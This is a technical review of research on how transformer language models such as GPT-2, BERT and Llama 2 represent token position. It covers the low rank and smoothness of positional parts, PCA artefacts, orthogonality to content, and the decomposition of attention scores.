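The estimator returns 6 to 8 even when the positional part is only noise, probably because one of its assumptions fails. Donoho and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated, but they require that no singular value of the noise stands apart from the rest. Averages of word vectors are unlikely to meet that condition. If "the" makes up 5% of a corpus, 6,400 texts will contain it about 320 times at a given position, and that count will typically vary by about 17 either way. The count for a word with a frequency of one in 100,000 will vary by only about a quarter of an occurrence. The errors in the averages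 are therefore largest along the directions of a few very common tokens, and the method would count those directions as signal.

The estimated rank also depends on an upper limit that the user has to supply. The method treats the singular values beyond that limit as noise and extrapolates from them to estimate how large noise can get. The choice of limit matters when the singular values decline gradually. For example, if a table of 500 rows and 768 columns has $1/\sqrt{i}$ as its $i$-th singular value, nothing marks where signal ends and noise begins. The formula of Donoho and colleagues then keeps eight directions with an upper limit of 20, but four with a limit of 10.

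Donoho and colleagues advise that a method other than theirs may be better for counting the statistically significant directions. One example they mention is parallel analysis, which compares the measured singular values with those of simulated data that contain no signal. For hidden states, one could shuffle the positions separately within each text and recompute the position averages. This keeps each text's vectors but destroys their order, so the singular values of the new averages show how large such values become by chance. Only directions with singular values above this level would count as positional.

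Smoothness is less likely to arise by chance than a low rank. At layer 0, if "the" happens to be overrepresented at position 200, that has almost no bearing on how often it appears at position 201. Averages that reflected only sampling error should therefore jump from one position to the next. This makes the large low-frequency shares of GPT-2 and BLOOM better evidence of a real curve than their rank estimates.

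### Replication

Ning and colleagues (November 2025) come closest to a recent replication. They used a different kind of text, books published before 1919, and a window twice as long as Song and Zhong's. They averaged GPT-2's hidden states over texts and over a range of middle layers, then plotted the result along every pair of the first six principal components. All fifteen plots show a clear pattern across positions, which they describe as a helix in many dimensions. The curve looked nearly identical whether or not they first scaled the hidden states to length one.

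This result helps reconcile the two kinds of rank. The ordered structure in these plots continues through at least six directions, whereas a stable rank of 1.9 might lead one to expect only two. That is more consistent with the estimate of 11, despite the estimator's weaknesses.

Ning and colleagues' replication includes plots but no rank estimates or frequency shares, so it cannot confirm any of Song and Zhong's numbers. Averaging over layers can also hide differences between them, although a separate plot in the same study shows a wavy pattern in each layer. It is also unclear which model they ran, because they name GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but number its layers from 0 to 11, which fits the smallest GPT-2. The rotary model in their study, LLaMa-7B, produced a different shape.

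No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the rank and frequency measurements on a newer language model, so the numerical evidence for a smooth, low-dimensional curve still comes only from the four models that Song and Zhong measured in 2023.

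## Why is the curve smooth, and why does it look like a spiral?

Song and Zhong trace both the low rank and the slow waves to smoothness. They prove that if the Gram matrix of the positional parts changes gradually from one position to the next, a few slow cosine waves can approximate it closely. The proof assumes smoothness, so it doesn't explain why training a transformer produces a smooth curve.

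### From smoothness to a few slow waves

Let $G$ be the Gram matrix after scaling each positional part to length one, so that its entries are cosines. Let the columns of $F$ be the $k$ slowest waves of the discrete cosine transform, with entries $\cos(\pi j(t-\tfrac12)/T)$ for $j = 0, \dots, k-1$. According to the theorem, there is a $k$-by-$k$ matrix $B$ for which

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\big\|G - FB(FB)^\top\big\|_{\text{op}} \;\le\; \frac{c_m}{k^m}\,\max_{t,t'}\big|\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde G_{t,t'}\big|$$

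The left side is the error of the approximation. The operator norm is the largest singular value of a matrix, and $T$ vectors of length one have total energy $T$, so dividing by $T$ expresses the error as a share of that total. On the right, $\tilde G$ is an enlarged copy of $G$, $\Delta^{(m,m)}$ takes differences between neighbouring entries $m$ times in each direction, and $c_m$ depends only on $m$. If the differences stay bounded for $m=2$, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter. The columns of $FB$ are weighted sums of $k$ waves, so the approximation has rank at most $k$.

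The proof uses Fourier analysis, which treats a list as a ring in which the last entry is next to the first. Positions 1 and 512 have very different positional parts, so closing the ring would create a jump. Song and Zhong avoid the jump by joining the list to its mirror image, which turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1. They mirror both the rows and the columns of $G$ to get $\tilde G$, which has $N = 2T$ rows and columns.

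They then take differences between neighbours. For a list, the scaled difference is $N(x_s - x_{s-1})$, which approximates the slope of the underlying curve and does not shrink as the window grows. For the table, they take differences along the rows and the columns. Because the entries of $G$ are inner products, the result has a simple geometric meaning. If $p_t$ is the positional part at $t$, scaled to length one, the difference is

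$$N^2\,(p_t - p_{t-1})\cdot(p_{t'} - p_{t'-1})$$

This is the inner product of two steps along the curve, multiplied by $N^2$. It stays bounded as the window grows only if each step has a length of order $1/N$.

Differences limit the fast waves. Suppose a cosine wave completes $j$ cycles around the ring. Taking the scaled difference gives a wave with the same number of cycles, and multiplies the amplitude by

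$$2N\sin(\pi j/N) \;\ge\; 4j \qquad \text{for } 1 \le j \le N/2$$

The amplitude of wave $j$ in the original list is therefore at most its amplitude in the $m$-th differences, divided by $(4j)^m$. If those differences are bounded, the fast waves must be weak. This argument does not limit the flat wave, because the differences of a constant list are all zero, so the theorem assumes that the vectors sum to zero, which removes the flat wave.

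Each frequency entry of a two-dimensional table corresponds to one wave along the rows and one along the columns. Song and Zhong discard every entry in which either wave is too fast. The fast wave contributes a factor of order $k^{-m}$, and they bound the other wave's factor by one. The remaining entries form a block of slow waves, which they can write as $FB(FB)^\top$ because a Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

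The published constant, $6/(8k)^m$, is too small because of an error in the lemma that limits the fast waves. The lemma bounds the factor for wave $j$ by $1/(8j)$, which is $1/(4N)$ at $j = N/2$, but the exact factor there is $1/(2N)$. Correcting the error does not change the rate $k^{-m}$. The printed theorem also puts the one-half on the wrong index, giving the waves as $\cos(\pi(s-\tfrac12)(t-1)/T)$. Mirroring the list produces the waves given above.

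### What the theorem needs

The positional parts sum to zero by definition, but usually not after each is scaled to length one. In the worked example with two texts, the positional parts (−2, 1, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) sum to (0, −0.11, 0) after scaling. In GPT-2, the sum may be much further from zero. If the vectors summed to zero, the flat wave would have no energy, but the slowest wave in Song and Zhong's frequency table has 39.4% of the energy. Either the vectors behind that table do not sum to zero, or the table starts at the wave after the flat one. The proof does not depend on unit length, so the theorem still applies to the unscaled Gram matrix, as long as the window includes every position used to compute the global mean.

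Mirroring removes the jump at the ends of the list but can leave a kink. For example, a straight line that rises from 0 to 1 over the window rises to a peak and falls again after mirroring. Its scaled first differences are about 2 on the way up and −2 on the way down, however long the window is. The second differences are zero along the slopes, but at the turning points their size is $2N$, which grows with the window. A bound that uses the largest difference is therefore useless for $m=2$. Unless the curve levels off at both ends, the theorem guarantees a rate of only $1/k$, even if the curve is otherwise smooth. The true decay can be faster. For a straight line, the amplitudes fall as $1/j^2$ because only the second differences at the turning points are large.

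The bound also depends on the size of the differences. Any finite table has a largest difference, and if it is big enough, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. Song and Zhong support smoothness with plots of the Gram matrix and with the frequency shares, so the theorem explains their measurements qualitatively but doesn't predict that ten waves hold 99.7% of the energy.

### Does the spiral show more than smoothness?

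PCA tends to turn any gradually changing sequence into waves, including sequences that contain no oscillation. A path of four points is enough to see this: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1). Every step is at right angles to the others, and the path never turns back. Subtracting the average, (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), and applying PCA gives these coordinates:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Share of variance |
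|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.85 | 68% |
| Component 2 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 | 20% |
| Component 3 | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 12% |

Components 1, 2 and 3 are half a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles of a cosine wave. Component $j$ is exactly $\cos(\pi j(t-\tfrac12)/4)$, up to a scale factor. Plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a U. The components are also cosine waves for any other number of equal steps at right angles, because the centred Gram matrix of such a path undoes taking second differences, which only rescales these waves.

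Random steps in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so a random walk behaves in nearly the same way. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that component $j$ of a long walk is a cosine wave with a share of the variance of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

The first three components account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, plots of one component against another closely followed Lissajous curves, the looping paths a point traces when its horizontal and vertical coordinates oscillate at different frequencies.

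A random walk is too rough to meet the smoothness condition in Song and Zhong's theorem. If the whole walk has size about one, each step has length about $1/\sqrt{T}$ rather than $1/T$, so the scaled differences grow with the window length. The slow waves still appear because they require only that nearby points resemble each other more than distant ones, which is a much weaker condition.

Neuroscientists have seen the same effect in brain recordings. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another. Shinn called these phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists their usual signs: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Dyer and Kording warn that very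 different datasets can have the same slow components, which makes it hard to infer from the components what produced the data.

GPT-2's numbers are fairly close to those of such generic curves. Song and Zhong compute their shares from the squared entries of the transformed Gram matrix, which gives extra weight to strong components. By that measure, the three slowest waves account for 98% of an ideal random walk whose vectors keep their original lengths, and the ten slowest account for more than 99.9%. GPT-2's shares are 95.4% and 99.7%. The stable rank is $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, for a random walk and about 1.9 for GPT-2.

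A small change to the random walk removes even that difference. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) is about the vectors for words such as months and years, but its mathematics applies to any Gram matrix whose entries depend only on distance. In one case, the inner products decay exponentially with distance in a window with open ends. If the inner product falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) over the full window, the paper's formula gives a stable rank of 1.9. Vectors with no structure beyond a gradual loss of similarity would therefore have the same stable rank as GPT-2's.

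The same formulas help explain the curve's shape. For a sequence that closes on itself, like the months, Karkada and colleagues derive pairs of sine and cosine waves with equal frequency and amplitude, and the strongest pair forms a circle. For an open sequence, like historical years, the two strongest components have different frequencies and form an open loop. How far the loop closes depends on how fast similarity fades with distance. If similarity hardly fades within the window, the curve is the same U as for the random walk. If it falls by a factor of $e$ over a quarter of the window, the strongest component turns back about 69% of the way from the middle to either end, so the tips of the U bend inwards. In a plot, this can easily be mistaken for the start of a spiral.

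Several full turns in the first two components would be harder to explain this way, because with exponential decay and open ends, the strongest component completes between half a cycle and one cycle. But GPT-2's spiral cannot have many strong turns, since nearly all its energy is in waves of about one cycle or less over 512 positions. The six ordered components that Ning and colleagues plotted are not strong evidence of special structure either, because a random walk also gives an orderly curve for every pair of components.

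The curve's smoothness is visible in the Gram matrix, which involves no projection, so it is a property of the model rather than an artefact of PCA. The spiral shape comes mostly from PCA.

A study would need to find a feature that a generic smooth curve lacks in order to show more than smoothness. *From Neurons to Neutrons* makes this kind of argument about small networks trained to predict the properties of atomic nuclei. The networks' vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones, which gradual change along the number line would not explain. For positional parts, a comparable finding might be a fast wave stronger than its slower neighbours, or a break at a particular position.

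### Why would training produce a smooth curve?

GPT-2's learned position vectors are smooth, although no rule required them to be. Song and Zhong suspect the smoothness comes from language itself, and argue that it helps attention heads focus on nearby tokens.

The curve may be smooth because neighbouring positions in ordinary text give the model almost the same prediction task. If training windows begin at arbitrary places in a document, the word at position 200 is as likely to be a verb, or to end a sentence, as the word at position 201, so training pushes the two position vectors in similar directions. Positions 200 and 400 also contain similar words, but they are at different distances from other words in the window, and a model that uses distance needs to distinguish them. A gradual curve keeps neighbouring vectors similar while separating distant ones. This explanation is an inference,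 and nobody appears to have derived the curve from the statistics of text.

Karkada and colleagues have such a derivation for certain groups of words. They found that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them, and they proved that this regularity leads simple word-embedding models to arrange the months in a circle. The circle remained even when they removed all the co-occurrence statistics for pairs of months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information. This makes it more plausible that regularities in text could shape the positional curve too, but their theory is about which words occur together and doesn't cover token positions.

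Song and Zhong tested the role of the data by training a small transformer to add numbers of five to ten digits. The model had four layers, four heads and 256-dimensional hidden states, and it read sums such as "12345+67890=80235" one character at a time. After 10,000 training steps, it answered more than 99% of new sums of these lengths correctly.

Its positional parts were not smooth. The Gram matrix had visible breaks, and the ten slowest waves explained only about 50% of the energy. Even 50% overstates the smoothness, because the model's window had only 33 positions. With 33 positions, ten waves would explain about 30% of the energy of completely unrelated vectors, compared with 2% for 512 positions.

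Song and Zhong trained another small transformer, with six layers and a window of 128, on Shakespeare, also one character at a time. Its ten slowest waves explained 84.0% on unfamiliar text from Wikipedia, where unrelated vectors would give about 8%. The two models differ somewhat in size and training but share the same general design, so the contrast supports the claim that smoothness in a transformer depends on the data.

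The addition model also failed on sums shorter than those in training. Song and Zhong tested it on 1,000 sums of each length, then repeated the experiment with RoPE in place of learned position vectors:

| Digits | Learned position vectors | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 38.5% |

The RoPE model's positional parts were not smooth either. Song and Zhong believe that non-smoothness is probably an intrinsic obstacle to arithmetic.

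The breaks in the averages could instead come from the structure of the sums, which would explain the data at least as well. Positions in a sum have different roles, and a model that has learned the task should treat them differently. If each sum starts at position 1, the first five positions in the training data always hold digits of the first number. The plus sign falls between positions 6 and 11, and the equals sign between 12 and 22. Around these boundaries, the mix of characters and the work the model has to do change abruptly from one position to the next. The averages would then have breaks even if the model represented position itself smoothly, because the average at each position also includes the effect of the characters that tend to occur there.

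The same facts explain the failure on short sums, with no need to assume smoothness. In a sum of two four-digit numbers, the plus sign is at position 5, but no plus sign appeared there during training. The model may have learned that position 5 always holds a digit. Untrained position vectors cannot be the cause, because the longer sums in training used every position that short sums use.

The two addition models also weaken the case for smoothness as the bottleneck. Both have broken Gram matrices, yet the RoPE model is almost four times as accurate on four-digit sums. Something besides the presence of breaks must affect how well a model handles new lengths, unless this single pair of small models differs by chance.

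A better test would change which characters occur at each position without changing the arithmetic. One could put a random number of blank characters in front of every training sum, so that digits, plus signs and equals signs occur at many more positions. If the positional parts became smooth but the model still failed on short sums, non-smoothness could not be the main obstacle. If accuracy rose along with smoothness, the cause would still be unclear, because the model would also have been trained on plus signs in new positions. To isolate the effect of smoothness, one could keep the original sums and add a training penalty for differences between neighbouring position vectors.

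## Is the positional part orthogonal to content?

Song and Zhong reported in 2023 that the positional parts in GPT-2 and BERT are nearly orthogonal to the context means. The averaging doesn't force this result, since it only makes the inner products between the two sets sum to zero, and individual ones could still be large.

Near-orthogonality limits how much context interferes with reading position. Suppose the positional part and the context mean both have length 10, and a later layer reads position by taking the inner product of the hidden state with a unit vector along the positional part. The positional part contributes 10 to the result, while the context mean contributes 0.5 if the cosine between the two is 0.05, and 3 if it is 0.3.

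### The measurements of 2023

Song and Zhong call this near-orthogonality incoherence. Their text defines the measure as the largest cosine, ignoring signs, between any positional part and any context mean:

$$\max_{t,c}\ \frac{|\text{pos}_t\cdot\text{ctx}_c|}{\|\text{pos}_t\|\,\|\text{ctx}_c\|}$$

A small value therefore means high incoherence. The caption of their results table describes the measure differently, as an average cosine. These are the values on two datasets, averaged over layers:

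| Model | Cosine between positional parts and context means |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.051 and 0.039 |
| BERT | 0.046 and 0.043 |
| BLOOM | 0.158 and 0.148 |
| Llama 2 | 0.19 and 0.32 |

The average cosine can be much smaller than the largest one. In the version of the worked example with context means of (3, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, 0), the largest cosine is 0.89 and the average absolute value is 0.60, but the average with signs is zero because the positive and negative cosines cancel. The same cancellation would bring the average with signs close to zero for almost any model, so the published numbers are informative only if Song and Zhong took absolute values before averaging.

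The values for GPT-2 look more like averages than maxima. If its positional parts all lay in one plane of its 768-dimensional space and the 6,400 context means pointed in random directions, the largest cosine would still be about 0.15, three times the reported 0.051. For 0.051 to be the maximum, the network would have to separate the two sets far better than chance. The comparisons below therefore treat the values as average sizes.

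The averages over layers also hide large differences, with standard deviations of up to 0.27. If a set of non-negative numbers has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, its largest member is at least $m + s^2/m$, which is never less than $2s$. So in at least one layer the cosine was above 0.5, and the positional parts and context means were far from orthogonal.

### What counts as a small cosine?

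Song and Zhong give about 0.1 as the value for random vectors. By that standard GPT-2 and BERT are more orthogonal than chance, and BLOOM and Llama 2 are less so. But the average size of the cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions is much smaller, approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

The average absolute cosine between two random vectors is 0.029 in 768 dimensions and 0.012 in 4,096, the hidden-state size of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In 768 dimensions, 0.1 is about the largest absolute cosine among a hundred or so random pairs. If the table shows averages, the right baseline is 0.029, and GPT-2's 0.051 is above it.

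Neither baseline fits vectors that fill only a few directions, partly because such vectors provide few independent comparisons. With 512 positions and 6,400 texts there are more than three million pairs, and if the vectors were all independent, the average over those pairs would hardly vary by chance. But if the positional parts lay along one line and the context means along another, every pair would have the same cosine, apart from its sign. The average would then be a single random draw, and in 768 dimensions such a draw exceeds 0.051 about one time in six. GPT-2's positional parts have a stable rank of about 1.9, so the model's value could easily be a little above or below 0.029 by chance.

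The other problem is that both sets of vectors come from the same network. If a transformer's hidden states vary mostly within a few directions, positional parts and context means must share those directions, so even unrelated vectors will have larger cosines. The average absolute cosine between random vectors is about 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.26 in ten. GPT-2's two values match the averages for about 245 and 420 dimensions, BLOOM's for 26 and 30, and Llama 2's for 18 and 7. If GPT-2's hidden states effectively fill far fewer than 245 dimensions, 0.051 is lower than chance would give. Llama 2's values may mean only that a few directions dominate its hidden states.

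A fairer baseline would be the cosines between the positional parts and random vectors with the same spread in each direction as the model's own hidden states. Without such a comparison, the table supports the claim that the cosines in GPT-2 and BERT are small, but not the claim that training made them smaller.

### Do context means represent topic?

Song and Zhong also compared the context means with one another. Means from the same document had much higher cosine similarities than means from different documents, so their Gram matrix shows the square blocks typical of grouped data. The context mean is therefore a plausible stand-in for topic.

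At GPT-2's input, it is easy to work out what the context mean contains. The added position vectors are the same for every text, so they drop out when we subtract the global mean, which leaves

$$\text{ctx}_c = \text{average token vector of text } c \;-\; \text{average token vector of all texts}$$

The context mean therefore starts out as a summary of word frequencies. Two passages from an article about football both contain "goal" and "match" more often than other texts do, so their context means shift in the same direction.

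However, passages from one document usually share an author, a style and a format as well as a topic, and any of these could produce the blocks. To separate them, one could compare articles on the same subject by different authors with articles on different subjects by the same author.

### Three meanings of "orthogonal to content"

"Content" can refer to the context means or to the particular token at a position. Song and Zhong's incoherence values compare the positional parts only with the context means. The small cosines therefore don't imply that the positional parts are also orthogonal to the residual term, or that position and content occupy separate subspaces, though other researchers might take "position is orthogonal to content" to mean either.

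The residual term contains most of what distinguishes one token from another. If the tokens in a window of 512 were independent draws, the context mean would keep only 1/512 of the variance in their vectors, and nearly all the rest would go into the residual term. Real texts repeat words, so the context mean's share is larger, but "dog" and "bit" in the same sentence still have the same context mean. A result for the context mean alone therefore doesn't carry over to the "semantic vector" of Dong and colleagues, which includes both terms.

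In the original worked example, the context means are exactly orthogonal to all three positional parts, but at position 1 the cosine between text A's residual term and the positional part is −0.89.

Small cosines don't imply separate subspaces either. Suppose the positional part has 768 equal entries, and the context means point both ways along each of the 768 coordinate axes. The cosine between the positional part and any context mean is then only $1/\sqrt{768}$ in size, or about 0.036, which is less than GPT-2's average. But the context means span the whole space, so the positional part lies entirely inside their subspace.

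### Token identity at the input of GPT-2

The best evidence on token identity comes from GPT-2's two input tables, one for positions and one for tokens. In a blog post, Simon compared the directions in which the vectors in each table vary most. The position vectors vary mostly along 30 directions. Simon calculated how much of each of the 768 token directions lies in the space spanned by these 30. If the two tables were unrelated, the expected share would be 30/768, or about 4%, for every token direction. Instead, the overlap is mostly with directions in which the token vectors barely vary.

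The strongest position directions also involve only about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so adding a position vector to a token vector is close to storing it in coordinates the token vector doesn't use. In the comments on *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia found that the token vectors of the smallest GPT-2 lie mostly outside the three main directions of the position vectors.

Simon also found a small overlap with the strongest token directions, and could not explain it. One possible cause is that he compared the tables without subtracting their averages. The strongest direction of each table may be the average of its vectors, and the two averages could be similar. Subtracting the global mean would remove such an overlap.

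These results describe the model before its first layer. Later layers could move token information into the positional directions, which the 2023 measurements would not detect. One could test for this by averaging the residual terms of each common token, such as "the" or "dog", over many texts and positions, and comparing the averages with the positional parts at every layer.

### Separate subspaces

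Researchers have a standard measure for the overlap of two subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) defines it using the projections $P_A$ and $P_B$ onto subspaces $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{overlap}(A,B) = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(P_A P_B)}{\min(d_A, d_B)}$$

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the dimensions of the subspaces. The overlap is 0 if every direction in one subspace is at right angles to every direction in the other, and 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller.

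The baseline depends on how many directions one counts. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on text-to-image models, points out that two random subspaces of $k$ dimensions have an expected overlap of $k/d$. For two 11-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2, this is 0.014. But content probably needs many more dimensions than position does. A random 300-dimensional subspace would have an expected overlap of 0.39 with the 11 positional dimensions, and if content varies at least slightly in all 768 directions, the overlap is 1 by definition.

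A more useful measure is the share of the contextual remainder's squared length that lies in the positional directions. *Keep It CALM* uses a similar measure for its own word vectors. For 11 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, the expected share is 1.4%, so a much lower share in a trained model would suggest that content is closer to orthogonal to the positional directions than expected by chance.

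No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured either quantity for position and content in an ordinary language model. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) nonetheless cites Song and Zhong as evidence that the two signals occupy "nearly orthogonal subspaces", a stronger claim than the cosines support.

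Lequeu and colleagues then built the separation into a six-layer BERT-style encoder, which reserves 48 numbers of each hidden state for position and 720 for meaning. It performed about as well as comparison models without the split. On a question-answering test, it gave exactly the right answer 77% of the time, against 76% for a model with RoPE, and on a set of language-understanding tasks it scored 0.78 against 0.79. So a small encoder can work well with position and meaning in separate coordinates, though this doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a separation.

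Positional and content information mixed even though they had separate coordinates. The feed-forward networks in this encoder take both parts of the hidden state as input when updating each part. In deeper layers, the positional coordinates of tokens from the same sentence formed clusters that grew more distinct with each layer. Where a sentence ends depends on the text, so the positional coordinates contained information about content.

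The comparison model with ordinary learned position vectors also differed from GPT-2. The first two principal components of its position vectors were mainly fast waves and captured only 23.4% of the variance, against 94.1% in the separated model. Lequeu and colleagues shifted the positions of each training text by a random amount, which may have affected this result. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to use position vectors that do not fit into a small, smooth subspace.

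*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses an unsupervised method to divide hidden states into subspaces, and identifies one 32-dimensional subspace as position information. This is consistent with a positional subspace, but it doesn't measure how much position information the other subspaces contain.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) reports such a measurement for a model with multi-head latent attention, which passes each token's content through a short vector, here of 128 numbers, while RoPE supplies position separately. A linear classifier had to predict which of 16 position ranges a token came from. It was right 21.7% of the time using the content vector and 37.2% using the full hidden state. The paper calls the lower figure "barely above chance", but chance is 6.25%, so the classifier was about three and a half times as accurate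 as guessing. Some of the accuracy above chance may come from words that are more common at the start of a text than later, which would let a classifier estimate position from content alone.

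## Does attention treat position and content separately?

Attention multiplies hidden states by trained query and key matrices before comparing them, and these matrices can mix directions that were at right angles. Small cosines between the positional parts and the context means therefore don't show that attention keeps position and content separate. To find out whether it does, Song and Zhong split the attention score itself.

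### The four terms of an attention score

Suppose the token at position $t$ attends to the token at position $s$. The query and key matrices combine into one matrix, $W = W_q W_k^\top/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query, and the score is $h_t^\top W h_s$. Set the global mean aside and write each hidden state as a positional part plus a contextual remainder $r$. Multiplying out gives

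$$h_t^\top W h_s = \underbrace{\text{pos}_t^\top W\, \text{pos}_s}_{\text{position–position}} + \underbrace{\text{pos}_t^\top W\, r_s}_{\text{position–content}} + \underbrace{r_t^\top W\, \text{pos}_s}_{\text{content–position}} + \underbrace{r_t^\top W\, r_s}_{\text{content–content}}$$

The position–position term is the same in every text. The content–content term compares what the two tokens contribute beyond their positions. The two cross terms let a token's position increase its attention to certain content, or its content increase its attention to certain positions.

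The cross terms can be nonzero even when the positional part and the remainder are orthogonal. For example, if the positional part is (1, 1) and the remainder is (1, −1), their cross term is 0 when $W$ is the identity matrix, but 2 − 1 = 1 when $W$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The cross terms vanish for every orthogonal pair only if $W$ is a multiple of the identity, possibly with an extra block that acts within the positional directions.

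Layer normalisation rescales each hidden state before attention by an amount that depends on position and content together, so the split is exact only for the normalised vectors. The global mean $\mu$ also adds terms to the expansion. Softmax cancels $h_t^\top W\mu$ because it is the same for every key, but $\mu^\top W h_s$ differs between keys and remains.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, tested a related split in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, where each hidden state is still a token vector plus a position vector. Gibson approximated each key as the sum of a position component and a content component. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so this sum becomes a product of a position factor and a token factor. The approximation typically moved 5% of the attention to different positions, compared with the true attention weights. The result covers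 six heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content, so it is a favourable case for the approximation.

A cross term can also be essential. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small transformers to match one-dimensional images of ten pixels with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19". They expanded the attention scores of a one-layer model using its learned token and position vectors. The content–position term sloped across the image, which made some heads favour the object on the right and others the object on the left. When they deleted this term, accuracy at telling left from right fell to near chance (50%).

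The query in this experiment always comes from a special token in the first position, whose input vector is the same for every image. Averaging over images would assign that whole vector to position, so the crucial term would count as position–position. The result therefore doesn't contradict Song and Zhong, but it shows that a term's name depends on how one splits the vectors.

### Induction heads

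An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Marie Curie" occurs early in a text and the text later reaches "Marie" again, the head attends to the earlier "Curie" and makes "Curie" more likely as the next word. Song and Zhong plotted the four terms for heads with three attention patterns involved in this behaviour. The position–position term dominated in a head that attends to neighbouring tokens. The content–content term dominated in a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token, and in one that attends to the token after such a copy. They concluded that induction heads match tokens rather than memorise relative positions.

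Content alone can point to the token after a match. The usual explanation is that a head in an earlier layer has copied "the previous token was Marie" into the hidden state of "Curie". That information differs between texts, so averaging leaves it in the contextual remainder. The content–content term can therefore contain information about word order that a position-based head supplied earlier.

This evidence is correlational. Song and Zhong selected representative heads and compared the plot of each term with the attention pattern. They did not delete a term to see whether the pattern disappeared, a test that Yamamoto and colleagues did run in their small model.

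### What the query-key weights look like

If attention handles position and content separately, the weights should show it. Song and Zhong propose that $W$ has this form in most heads:

$$W = VLV^\top + D + \text{noise}$$

The roughly 20 columns of $V$ are the strongest directions of the positional parts, and $L$ is a small matrix that specifies how a head combines them. $D$ is a diagonal matrix, which scales each coordinate separately. On this account, the head uses $L$ to handle position and $D$ to compare tokens.

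To show the structure, they took the diagonal of $W$ as $D$ and subtracted it. They rewrote the rest in coordinates that start with the strongest positional directions, then set every entry below a threshold to zero. In many heads of GPT-2 and BERT, the remaining nonzero entries clustered in the top-left corner, in a block of about 20 by 20. In GPT-2, a block that size holds only about one in 1,500 of the matrix's entries, so the clustering is unlikely to be due to chance.

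But thresholding shows only where the largest entries are, not how much of the matrix they account for. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) points out that the rank of $W$ cannot exceed the length of a query vector, which is 64 in GPT-2. If all 768 diagonal entries of $D$ are non-zero, $D$ has rank 768, so the "noise" must cancel most of it and cannot be small or random.

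Suppose an idealised head compares hidden states along 64 random directions and ignores the other 704. The diagonal entries of its $W$ average 0.083, while the others are typically about 0.01 in size. A threshold of 0.05 would remove nearly all the off-diagonal entries, although they hold 92% of the matrix's sum of squares. This head would still favour matching tokens. For vectors of equal length, its cross terms would typically be about an eighth as large as the score of a perfect match.

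The diagonal is also a problem, because it removes the cross terms for every orthogonal pair only if all its entries are equal. Unequal entries matter less if position and content use different coordinates, because a diagonal matrix never mixes coordinates. Simon's comparison showed that GPT-2's input tables come close to this separation.

### A theorem about factorisation

Song and Zhong also ask what attention could gain from near-orthogonality. The attending token's vector is $x = c + p$ and the attended token's vector is $x' = c' + p'$, where $c$ and $c'$ are content vectors, $p$ and $p'$ are positional vectors, and none is longer than one. The attention weight before normalisation is $K_W(x,x') = \exp(x^\top W x')$. It always splits into four factors, one for each term of the score $x^\top W x'$, but all four use the same $W$. If a head has to compare positions differently from content,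 it would benefit from a separate matrix for each.

Theorem 2 states when this is possible. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest inner product, ignoring signs, between any content vector and any positional vector. If $W = W_{cc} + W_{cp} + W_{pc} + W_{pp}$, then

$$K_W(x,x') = (1+O(\varepsilon))\; K_{W_{cc}}(c,c')\; K_{W_{cp}}(c,p')\; K_{W_{pc}}(p,c')\; K_{W_{pp}}(p,p')$$

provided each of the four matrices is sparse in a particular sense. It must be a sum of at most $s$ terms $a\,uv^\top$, where $s$ is a fixed small number, $a$ lies between −1 and 1, and $u$ and $v$ come from the matching sets of vectors. For $W_{cp}$, for example, $u$ is a content vector and $v$ a positional one.

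The proof checks that each matrix nearly ignores the vectors meant for the others. Consider what happens when $W_{cc}$ meets a positional vector:

$$c^\top W_{cc}\, p' = \sum_{k\le s} a_k\,(u_k\cdot c)(v_k\cdot p')$$

Since $v_k$ is a content vector and $p'$ is positional, $|v_k\cdot p'|$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The other factors are at most one, so the sum is at most $s\varepsilon$. The same argument bounds every unwanted combination, and together they change the score by at most $8s\varepsilon + 4s\varepsilon^2$.

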